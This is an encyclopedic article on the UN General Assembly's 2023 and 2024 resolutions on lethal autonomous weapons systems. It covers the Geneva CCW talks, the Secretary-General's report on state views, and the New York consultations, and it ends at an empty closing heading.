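# UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 2023–2024

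## The first resolution, 78/241, and the Geneva talks before it

Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was the UN General Assembly's first on weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the choice. Austria and 42 other states sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second Austrian-led resolution, 79/62, followed in December 2024. Before 78/241, governments had dealt with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mainly in Geneva, under a weapons treaty whose members decide by consensus. Almost ten years of meetings there had produced a list of principles and much disagreement, but no binding rule.

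### What an autonomous weapons system is

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits around a set area until a target appears and then attacks. According to *What are LAWS?*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), either an operator on the ground or sensors on board may locate the target. The munition meets the definition above only if the sensors do this, because otherwise a human has chosen what to hit. Such munitions date from the 1980s. Landmines, which go off on a trigger, and missile defence systems that detect and engage targets on their own are in the same category. None of these weapons needs artificial intelligence, since a pre-set sequence of actions is enough, though AI can let a system adjust to changing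 circumstances.

States have not agreed on a definition, as UNODA (2023) noted a few weeks before the Assembly took up the matter, and they disagree mostly about how broad it should be. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recorded the main positions in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Russia argued in 2018 that the talks should concern future weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence and leave existing systems alone. India suggested in 2019 that a key mark of such a weapon was the capacity to learn or to redefine its own objective, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Under a narrow definition, new rules would apply to weapons that hardly anyone possesses, while under a broad one they could also cover weapons that armies have had for decades. Supporters of new rules therefore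 keep having to explain that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) put it in a paper arguing for a treaty.

The broad reading, based only on what the weapon does, has gained support. In May 2023 it had wide support in Geneva, but not enough for agreement. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group that meets there, has similar provisional wording, which refers to a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. In December 2025 the opening clause on scope was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

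Even the word "lethal" is contested. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, prefers to drop it because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, not its design, and because the same weapon may injure people or only damage property.

### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The CCW is a framework to which states attach protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines or incendiary weapons, and they could add one on autonomous weapons. It had 125 parties in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association, and 128 according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). More than sixty UN members remain outside it.

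Informal talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. In 2016 the parties, formally called High Contracting Parties, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which started work the next year. Every party may take part in the group, and observer states, international organisations and campaigners may attend.

Nothing passes in the CCW if one party objects. Angela Kane, writing for the Carnegie Council in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thought this rule was "clearly important" to the governments that chose the forum in 2013, because a majority can outvote a reluctant state in the General Assembly. The rule also applies to the group's mandate, the wording of its reports and its procedure. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia asked to postpone a five-day session, complaining among other things that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly from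 Moscow. Boulanin reports that delegates were still arguing two days in about whether they could hold the session, until the chair turned it into an informal meeting.

The treaty provides a way around a single state's objection. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 250 campaign groups, has pointed out that under Article 8 a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees (currently 65 or more), a negotiating conference open to all states follows. Russia alone could not stop such a conference from meeting, but it would not have to join the resulting protocol.

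The best-known product of the talks is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in November 2019. Ten of them dated from 2018. The first is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. The second is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others cover legal reviews of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists, and the need to avoid anthropomorphising the technology. The principle that states added in 2019 concerns "human–machine interaction". Most delegations preferred to speak of human control, but the United States insisted on "human judgement" and had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report. The principles mostly restate existing law, and they prohibit no particular weapon.

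The more ambitious two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the development and use of all others. By 2022, according to Boulanin, most states could accept it as a possible way to proceed, but they understood it differently. Some wanted to spell out limits that humanitarian law already imposed. Others wanted to go further on ethical and human rights grounds. Argentina and Palestine, for instance, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons directed against people. States also disagreed about legal form. Argentina and ten other states submitted a draft protocol. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly proposed principles and good practices, arguing that "form should follow function" and that talk of a treaty was premature.

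Almost none of this reached the group's reports. In 2021 Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft report, and the chair had to issue it as a personal summary. The group adopted a report in 2022, after delegates had deleted nearly everything of substance. Their remaining recommendation was to "intensify" consideration of the proposals.

In May 2023 the group finally agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. The campaign group Article 36, in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), called this statement circular, a view many campaigners shared. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the ICRC concluded that it "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", because it gave no guidance on which weapons would fail the test. That seems right about the statement itself, since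 breaking humanitarian law was already illegal with any weapon. Japan's delegate, however, called the consensus "meaningful" in the debate covered by the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The group's report also included a more useful passage saying that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, though Article 36 pointed out that this duty applied only "where necessary".

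The mandate for the next three years came out of the CCW's annual meeting on 15–17 November 2023. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, report that Russia objected on the first day to letting observers, including the Red Cross, speak in formal session. Russia kept its objection after a day of debate, so the parties never confirmed their rules of procedure and met informally throughout. They settled the mandate behind closed doors, partly after hours, when the building's energy-saving system had reportedly switched off the lights.

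The group's mandate, set out in the CCW's *Final report* (2023), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something else, such as a political declaration. The group would meet for ten days a year, finish "preferably before the end of 2025", and report to the Seventh Review Conference, the members' five-yearly stocktaking, in November 2026. Varella and Acheson saw in the mandate an "illusion of moving closer to negotiations", while the group's Dutch chair later called it a "carefully crafted formula" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Later events partly supported both views. By September 2026 the work had produced a text that 76 states were ready to negotiate from, according to Automated Decision Research in *Over 70 states now support elements work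 at CCW GGE* (2026). At the Review Conference, however, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

A committee in New York had already approved the Austrian draft, on 1 November, when diplomats agreed on that mandate. It is hard to tell whether the vote made delegations in Geneva more willing to compromise, because nobody outside the delegations could watch. Article 36 had argued in May that Russia, the United States, China and India allowed small steps in the CCW because a complete failure would have made a rival process more likely. The same reasoning could explain the November agreement, but this is a guess.

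### How the question came to New York

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. A draft on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, where the same states can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs and explain how they voted. The full Assembly, or plenary, then votes again, and only that second vote adopts the resolution. A majority is enough, and nobody has a veto. A resolution of this sort is only a recommendation, so it can't oblige any state to negotiate or join a treaty. But the Assembly can give the Secretary-General tasks and set its own agenda, and Austria's draft used both powers.

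Austria had gauged support a year earlier, when it read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on 21 October 2022 on behalf of 70 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The signatories stressed "the necessity for human beings to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement" in the use of weapons. This phrase combined the rival terms from the Geneva talks, so no state had to give up the one it preferred. The signatories also referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits", without saying whether those should be binding. In *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 thought the politics mattered more than the wording, which Austria had kept broad enough to avoid the contentious points.

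Several conferences outside the CCW followed in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military AI in The Hague in mid-February. A week later, Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments, and more than thirty of them endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for "the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument. Luxembourg held a conference in April. In September, fifteen Caribbean states endorsed a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago, as Human Rights Watch recounted in *Killer Robots* (2024).

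The 2026 deadline comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted a prohibition since 2018. His policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* (July 2023) recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". Following the same two-tier approach, it would prohibit systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots quoted the recommendation with approval, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the timeframe "bold".

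On 5 October Guterres repeated the date in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They called the autonomous targeting of people by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, published by the ICRC, was more specific about content. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on where, when and for how long forces may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force, as well as a human supervisor able to intervene and switch the system off.

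Austria's group tabled its draft a week later. Many governments already said they wanted a treaty, but supporters sought a resolution partly out of impatience. Stop Killer Robots (2023) emphasised the "10 years of international discussions without concrete outcomes". They also wanted wider participation. WILPF UK (2023), a women's peace organisation, argued that every other forum limited which states could take part, while the Assembly did not. Several delegations gave similar reasons for voting yes. Indonesia welcomed a dialogue that included states outside the CCW, and Brazil thought the Geneva process might benefit from "the fresher views of a wider audience". A resolution also asked little of hesitant governments. Article 36 had written in the spring that the task was to build confidence in a group of states from several regions, and requesting a report was an easy way to do that.

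The draft came out of consultations in Geneva and New York. According to the United Nations' record of the draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), 27 states sponsored it on 12 October and others joined later. The final total was 43 states, including Austria. *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), by Stop Killer Robots, gives the total as Austria plus 43, but its list of 43 names already includes Austria. The sponsors include Germany, Italy, Mexico, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and many small island states, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

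### What the Assembly adopted

The text runs to barely two pages: nine opening paragraphs of background, then four numbered paragraphs in which the Assembly acts.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) affirms in its first paragraph that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, in particular the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international human rights law. The 2019 Geneva principles mention the Charter and humanitarian law but not human rights. The addition matters because human rights law also governs force outside armed conflict, for example in policing. A later paragraph supports the inclusion of human rights law by citing a 2022 UN Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies.

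The resolution addresses benefits before dangers, stating that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare" and could in some circumstances help to protect civilians in conflict. Austria had used almost the same words in the 2022 statement. Russia nevertheless complained that the draft discussed only risks.

Two paragraphs then deal with those risks. One lists humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns about the technology. The other covers the risks to international stability from an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons, including to armed groups and other non-state actors. Human Rights Watch said earlier discussions had overlooked such questions.

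The sponsors deferred to the GGE twice. In the background section, the Assembly welcomes the group's "ongoing and valuable work" and its "significant progress", though the group's record in 2021 and 2022 was weaker than this praise suggests. In the first numbered paragraph, the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the problem "in particular through" the group. This wording allowed governments attached to the CCW to vote yes, but it also left room for work elsewhere, since "in particular" does not mean "only". The remaining background paragraphs acknowledge the 2023 conferences, the Red Cross, civil society, academia and industry, and the Secretary-General's efforts.

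The practical content is in the last three numbered paragraphs. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on how to address the challenges and on the human role in using force. He was to report back at the next session, with the replies in an annex. He was also to invite contributions from international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly then put an item titled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda for 2024. It had adopted the 2023 resolution under a broader item, "General and complete disarmament". The separate item meant that the Assembly would return to the subject the following autumn whatever happened in Geneva.

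The resolution does not define the weapons it covers. Its terms are also inconsistent, with most of the substantive paragraphs referring to "autonomous weapons systems" while the title, the request for views and the agenda item add "lethal". China, which abstained, objected to this confusion of terms, and Iran and Türkiye, which also abstained, regretted the lack of an agreed meaning. The resolution also contains no ban, not even the circular one from May 2023.

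The absence of human control from the resolution is more surprising, because 70 states had already described human control, judgement and involvement as necessary in the 2022 statement. A year later, the Assembly only asked for views on the role of humans. The resolution also omits calls for a treaty. It acknowledges the conference in Costa Rica and the Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace, but leaves out the conference's call for negotiations and the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline.

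The Assembly also did not give anyone a mandate to negotiate. Leaving one out was probably necessary to win such a large majority. The United States voted for the draft in committee but said it would not support a parallel process that undermined the GGE. Australia, Poland and South Korea also voted yes but insisted that Geneva remain the primary forum. It is unlikely that all four would have accepted a paragraph opening treaty talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots, which wanted such a paragraph, welcomed the resolution but conceded that it "does not go far enough to call for negotiations".

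## The Secretary-General's report, A/79/88: what states said

Resolution 78/241 gave the Secretary-General one substantial task, to find out what governments thought. On 1 February 2024, UNODA sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, to all member and observer states, and it wrote separately to the other contributors named in the resolution. The report includes the replies that arrived by 25 May, and UNODA posted later ones on its website. The report, General Assembly document A/79/88, is dated 1 July 2024 and runs to 179 pages. The UN released it on 6 August, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024).

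Most of those pages are replies. Annex I has a hundred pages from states and the European Union, though some entries are only extracts (Australia's is little more than a list of headings). Annex II has sixty pages from the ICRC and civil society groups. Scientists and industry were also invited to reply, but they have no heading of their own. The annexes follow a summary of state views, about thirteen pages long, and less than two pages of Guterres's own conclusions. States did not negotiate or approve these conclusions, and some had said in their replies that they opposed what he went on to recommend.

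The summary is hard to use without the annex because it almost never names the states that hold a view. It uses "several States" both for those that called for negotiations on a binding instrument and for those that considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. In Annex I, more than twenty individual states support a binding instrument of some kind. The only states that plainly call existing law sufficient are Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and, in slightly different words, the United States.

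The phrase "the view was expressed" is even less informative. Sometimes it introduces the view of a single government. The remark that human control is "not an end in itself" comes almost word for word from Israel, and a warning against seeking "absolute military superiority and hegemony" comes from China. But the drafters also used it to introduce the military benefits of autonomous weapons, which at least eight states had mentioned, including New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland.

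### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Austria, Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Mexico want to drop the word "lethal". Austria's reason is that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death. China and Israel want to keep the word, and China argued that dropping it would complicate the issue and stall the talks further. Pakistan offered a compromise in which "lethal" would refer to what a weapon can do by design, so the rules would apply whether or not anyone died in a given attack. This would keep the word but remove most of its effect, since nearly all weapons that apply force to a target can kill.

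It is harder to say whether the category includes air defence systems that armies have used for decades. Once someone activates the Patriot missile system's automatic mode, it detects, selects and engages incoming missiles without further human input, which fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Germany nevertheless called Patriot "automatic", because its algorithms are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), while those of autonomous systems work with probabilities. The Philippines excluded missile defences because interceptors only respond to an attack already under way.

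The United States made nearly the opposite point about Patriot and the naval Aegis system. It treated them as weapons that do select and engage targets, and cited their long use "without legal controversy" as evidence that such weapons are lawful. The report's summary merged all these arguments into one view held by "several States", though none of the three governments had made the whole argument. Germany's test also has a practical drawback. Singapore noted that an autonomous weapon can run on rule-based programming. Such a weapon could fall outside Germany's definition no matter how badly it distinguished soldiers from civilians.

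The State of Palestine worried about a different loophole. If a definition covers only weapons that act "without human intervention", a manufacturer can avoid the definition by adding a button that someone must press before the weapon fires, even if that person knows nothing about the target. Palestine called this a "nominal human input" and proposed that it not count as intervention. The Netherlands and the ICRC took the same position.

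Russia's definition was much narrower. It covered only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons, "other than ammunition", that carry out missions without any operator involvement. Read literally, it leaves out loitering munitions.

### Whether the law already requires human control

Even Russia called human control over these weapons "an important limitation", but states disagreed about whether it is a legal duty. Austria argued that the rules of war are addressed to people, so whoever authorises an attack must be able to predict and explain its foreseeable effects. In its view, using a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently control would violate humanitarian law. Brazil similarly found "an implicit requirement for meaningful human control" in the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, according to the summary of its separate submission in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview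 of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

In the same overview, Australia replied that international humanitarian law contains "no express" requirement for human control of a weapon. Israel went further, writing that international law contains no such requirement at all and that control is at most one way of meeting other obligations. South Korea also thought that compliance does not always depend on a degree of human involvement.

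Brazil's and Australia's positions are logically compatible, because a duty can be implicit without being express. The ICRC's submission suggests how both could be partly right. The ICRC wrote that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon at all stages, but does require control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. On that reading, a commander might comply by restricting where and for how long a weapon operates, without watching it throughout. Sri Lanka conceded that existing principles do not specifically require human control, and saw this as a reason to write a treaty.

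The United States objected to the concept of "meaningful human control", which it does not use in its own policies. It argued that the real task is to make sure machines do what commanders and operators intend. It added that some functions "might be better performed by a computer", so no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation.

Russia also rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as political and without legal meaning. But it listed ways to exercise control, including limits on targets, time, area and scale, and the ability to switch the system off. Austria's conditions for meaningful human control include most of the same limits. The two governments disagree mainly about who decides, since Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

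### Whether existing law is enough

No state disputed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The United Kingdom found "no gap" in it, Israel considered it sufficient for any future use in armed conflict, and Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. The United States wrote that existing law supplies the framework of prohibitions and restrictions. It had submitted draft articles to the GGE with six allies. The articles follow the two-tier approach, but both tiers come from existing law.

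Pakistan argued that if it were enough to say that humanitarian law applies, states would never have needed the CCW's existing protocols on particular weapons. Austria said that the law applies fully but is not developed enough for the problems that autonomy raises.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. New Zealand complained that there are no common standards for these legal reviews and no duty to share the results. It doubted that a review could reliably establish how an autonomous weapon would behave on a given occasion. Russia also noted that there is no set procedure or duty to publish, but saw this as a reason to leave reviews to each state.

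Israel distinguished the primary rules of humanitarian law, such as bans on weapons and rules on targeting, from concepts such as control, predictability and reliability, and considered it "problematic" to base prohibitions on those concepts. This legal objection would rule out much of what treaty supporters want, because most of the proposed bans use these concepts to identify the weapons they would prohibit.

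India neither endorsed nor rejected a treaty. It warned against stigmatising technologies that could help developing countries, and asked that further work start from what the GGE agreed in 2023 and prioritise definitions. It also said that states "inhabit differing security realities".

US allies were divided. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supported a new CCW protocol. Canada thought it was unclear what gaps a treaty would fill, and Japan asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. Norway was open to different forms of instrument but argued that a prohibition must be binding to be meaningful.

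### China's "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons

In its reply to the UN General Assembly request, China proposed classifying lethal autonomous weapons as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". States would consider a legal instrument, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, to prohibit the unacceptable ones, and take "necessary risk mitigation measures" for the rest. This looks like the two-tier approach, and it puts China closer to supporting a new binding ban than the United States or the United Kingdom. Unlike them, China saw "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing law is adequate.

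How much the ban would achieve depends on which weapons count as unacceptable. China referred to five characteristics it had already proposed. Its earlier papers for the GGE list them: lethality; autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes during the whole task; being impossible to stop once started; indiscriminate killing; and evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself and exceeds what people expected.

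If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, a loitering munition that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall signal would be acceptable, because someone can stop it. A munition that nobody can recall would also be acceptable if its software never changed after launch. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target. China could therefore support this ban with little effect on its own forces.

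China also wanted states to agree on definitions and technical characteristics before negotiating a binding instrument, which could delay a ban on unacceptable weapons for years. It opposed "blanket bans or restrictions" on the remaining weapons. Luxembourg, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka thought that work could proceed without an exact definition.

Germany's proposed ban is narrow too. It would apply to weapons that act outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and that can set their own objectives or change their mission without human approval. But Germany also proposed regulations to keep all other weapons with autonomous functions under human control, while China asked only for risk mitigation.

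### What a treaty would prohibit and regulate

Many states wanted to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The second group, described in paragraph 76 of the report, includes weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cannot tell combatants from civilians, or that cannot determine whether the expected civilian damage would be excessive. It also includes weapons designed to attack civilians or to cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects people cannot limit, control, or reliably predict and explain.

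Much of this list restates existing law. The condition about predicting and explaining effects is probably the most significant, because it could exclude some machine-learning systems even when nobody intends an unlawful attack.

Several states, including Fiji, Kiribati, Malawi and Palestine, would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC supported this prohibition because such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general profile of a target, and a profile is unlikely to cover all the signs that a soldier is surrendering, wounded or sick. It also objected on ethical grounds that killing by a machine process undermines the dignity of the victim and the human agency of whoever uses the force. Austria would prohibit targeting people only "in a manner that violates" human dignity, the principles of humanity or the public conscience. Norway only wanted states to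 address the question.

For weapons that would remain legal, states proposed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks. One proposed limit would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a civilian building that fighters had taken over. States also proposed testing, operator training, weapon registration, and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself.

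One item on the list, human approval of "any decision to use force", fits badly with the rest because it would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that needs a person's real approval before each attack is not autonomous. Italy came close to the same position when it wrote that a weapon could escape prohibition if an operator kept the final decision to apply force. France would let commanders assign target selection and engagement to a machine within a defined mission. Both governments support the two-tier approach, but they differ greatly on what "regulate" means.

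The benefits listed in paragraph 50 explain why some states resist strict rules. Autonomous weapons might be more precise, protect civilians better, expose fewer soldiers to danger and save labour. They might also avoid errors caused by an operator's physical or mental state or, according to Russia, by "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". Pakistan and Serbia, by contrast, counted the absence of compassion or empathy among the main objections to these weapons.

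The evidence on both sides was thin. Russia called it "commonly known" that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators, and neither Russia nor the United States, the United Kingdom, India or Israel gave test results in Annex I. On the other side, Ireland cited a review of 133 biased AI systems, of which 44 per cent showed gender bias and 26 per cent showed both gender and racial bias. But the reviewers had chosen only biased systems, from across the civilian economy, so the figures cannot show how common bias would be in weapons.

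### Counting the submissions

Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted the positions taken in the submissions. By August 2024 the Secretary-General had received 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations.

| Position | Submissions, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Some form of prohibition or regulation | 47 |
| A standard of human control | 36 |
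| Clear support for negotiating a binding instrument | 35 |
| The CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum | 27 |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | 12 |

The categories overlap. Pakistan and the Philippines, for example, want a treaty and want to negotiate it in the CCW. At least twelve submissions favoured some kind of rules without clearly supporting a binding instrument.

Individual states sent 49 of the 58 submissions, and one government could contribute to several. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply, joined a communiqué of Ibero-American leaders, and signed a joint paper by supporters of a draft CCW protocol.

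Klare and Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, counted 73 states but did not explain how. They probably included the states behind joint submissions. Annex I has individual entries from 43 states, including Palestine. Another 17 appear only in the Ibero-American communiqué or the protocol paper, which makes 60. The European Union's submission adds 14 more, bringing the total to 74, or 73 without Palestine, an observer state. The count of 49 individual replies is higher than 43 because it includes submissions outside the annex. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil and Chile, for instance, have entries in the campaign's overview but none of their own in Annex I.

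Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, warned that its summaries might contain translation errors. One probable error is the overview's statement that China wants a legal instrument for "acceptable" weapons as well. The UN's English translation mentions only risk mitigation for them. Still, the campaign did not count every doubtful case as support for a treaty. It recorded Canada as undeclared and Australia as opposed to a treaty for now.

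A larger problem is that states chose whether to reply. Forty-nine replied individually, about a quarter of the UN's members. Of the 43 with their own entries in Annex I, 18 are European and only three (Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone) are African. Fiji referred to 109 states in favour of a binding instrument, more than twice the number that replied individually, so many supporters evidently did not reply. The figure of 35 out of 58 therefore cannot show that 60 per cent of governments want a treaty. The replies are much better evidence of what particular governments will accept. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom all replied, and a refusal from Russia is evidence of Russia's position regardless of how many other states replied.

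### What Guterres concluded

Guterres found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for accountability, legal compliance and ethical decisions. Of the 58 submissions, 36 supported a standard of human control, so his description is fair by number, but it is less accurate for the states with the most advanced weapons. He also wrote that machines with the power and discretion to kill people are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them.

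He then repeated his call for a treaty by 2026, but in narrower terms than this condemnation. As in 2023, the ban would cover weapons that lack human oversight and cannot be used lawfully. Taken literally, the "and" would exempt an unsupervised weapon that has some lawful use. Guterres probably did not intend this, because he again rejected any autonomous targeting of people in the same paragraph.

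The Secretary-General's practical requests were more modest. He asked the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and asked other states to join the treaty or attend as observers. He called for wider ratification of the Geneva Conventions' additional protocols and the main human rights treaties. He encouraged the General Assembly to keep discussing autonomous weapons, and suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters in his report. Austria took up that suggestion in its next draft resolution.

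## The second resolution, 79/62, and the New York consultations

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. Austria again led the sponsors. The Assembly had asked for opinions in 2023, and this time it also called two days of talks on autonomous weapons in New York, open to every member state.

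### What changed in the text

Much of 79/62 repeats 78/241, but the sponsors added several passages. The 2023 resolution affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. The new one adds international criminal law, as the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* reported after the committee vote. Courts use this law to try individuals for war crimes, which usually require intent or knowledge. A prosecutor may struggle to prove either if the operator did not know which target the weapon would select.

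The Assembly also reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The statement is circular, and the GGE had already agreed on it in May 2023. But states outside the CCW, which had no part in the group's decision, could now vote for it.

In 2023, the Assembly had only asked for views on the human role. Resolution 79/62 stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" for accountability and compliance with the law. This is a modest step, and the wording still avoids "control", the term the United States had resisted in Geneva. The resolution also added miscalculation and the worsening of existing conflicts and humanitarian crises to the list of security risks. A new paragraph on capacity-building supports developing countries' participation in the talks.

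Two further additions concern the forum. The resolution reaffirms the General Assembly's role in international peace and security and mentions its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope", a phrase from Guterres's conclusions that summer. The Assembly also asked the GGE to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025. That date put little extra pressure on the group because its mandate already included it.

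Campaigners most often quoted an addition to the preamble, in which the Assembly notes "the repeated calls by the Secretary-General to urgently conclude negotiations" on a legally binding instrument that follows the two-tier approach. In UN drafting, noting these calls only acknowledges that Guterres made them, so a government that disagrees with him can still vote for the paragraph. To call for a treaty itself, the Assembly has to use a verb such as "decides" in a numbered paragraph. It did so in December 2016, when it decided to convene a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty within seven months. Resolution 79/62 contains no such decision on autonomous weapons.

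Resolution 79/62 went further than 78/241 by noting the Secretary-General's treaty recommendation, which the earlier resolution had left out. Russia objected to this addition and voted against the paragraph, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

### How the plan became two days of talks

Guterres had suggested informal consultations, but some campaigners wanted treaty negotiations. In August, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged states to move to another forum and begin negotiating there. Austria had also supported the call to conclude a treaty by 2026 in its reply to the Secretary-General.

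The sponsors' draft went through a round of diplomatic discussion before it became public. The programme for the United Nations' *Briefing on the First Committee Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) schedules two hours in Geneva on 26 September, about three weeks before Austria and fifteen other states tabled the text.

Most published accounts of what happened to the draft come from people who wanted a stronger one. Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, written for Article 36, attributes the two-day limit to "a concerted push" by states opposed to talks outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames "a small number of highly-militarised states" for the reduced scope, without naming them. Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, accuses France,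 the United Kingdom and the United States of "watering down and undermining" the resolution. Human Rights Watch (2024) says the resolution does not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States, vigorously opposed doing so".

None of these accounts quotes an earlier draft. The UN General Assembly record has only the text tabled on 18 October, known as L.77, and lists no revision. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a list by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, marks several other drafts that year as revised, but not L.77. The two-day limit was therefore probably already in the text when it was tabled, and any cuts probably came during the private consultations before then.

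The best evidence of cuts comes from the sponsors' side. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament director, told Klare (*UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024) that he regretted the final text authorised only two days of consultations and did not focus more explicitly on regulation. Kmentt was closely involved in the negotiations, so his comment supports Article 36's account of the two-day limit. He did not say who had insisted on it.

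Human Rights Watch's claim about a negotiating mandate is harder to accept as it stands, because it is doubtful that any draft proposed negotiations. In its October statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots (2024) described a proposal for informal consultations and called it "a positive step forward". US opposition to a mandate is plausible, since the United States warned against a parallel process in 2023, but the sponsors may have expected that opposition and never asked for a mandate.

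The voting also suggests that the sponsors were trying to satisfy France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Russia voted against it anyway, so concessions to Moscow gained nothing. Austria could have won a majority without the other three, but seems to have accepted a weaker text to keep the support broad. Even so, the final number of sponsors fell from 43 in 2023 to 28, with Germany and Italy among those missing.

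The compromise is in operative paragraphs 7 and 9 (reproduced in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025). The consultations were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the GGE's mandate and in a way that helped the group fulfil it. They were meant to improve understanding of the issues, which ruled out negotiation. Delegates were to cover the full range of views in the report, including matters that the GGE might not yet have discussed in detail. This wording reassured the GGE's defenders that the consultations would not compete with the group, while giving the consultations their own agenda, made up largely of issues the GGE had neglected.

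### The case for Geneva and the case for New York

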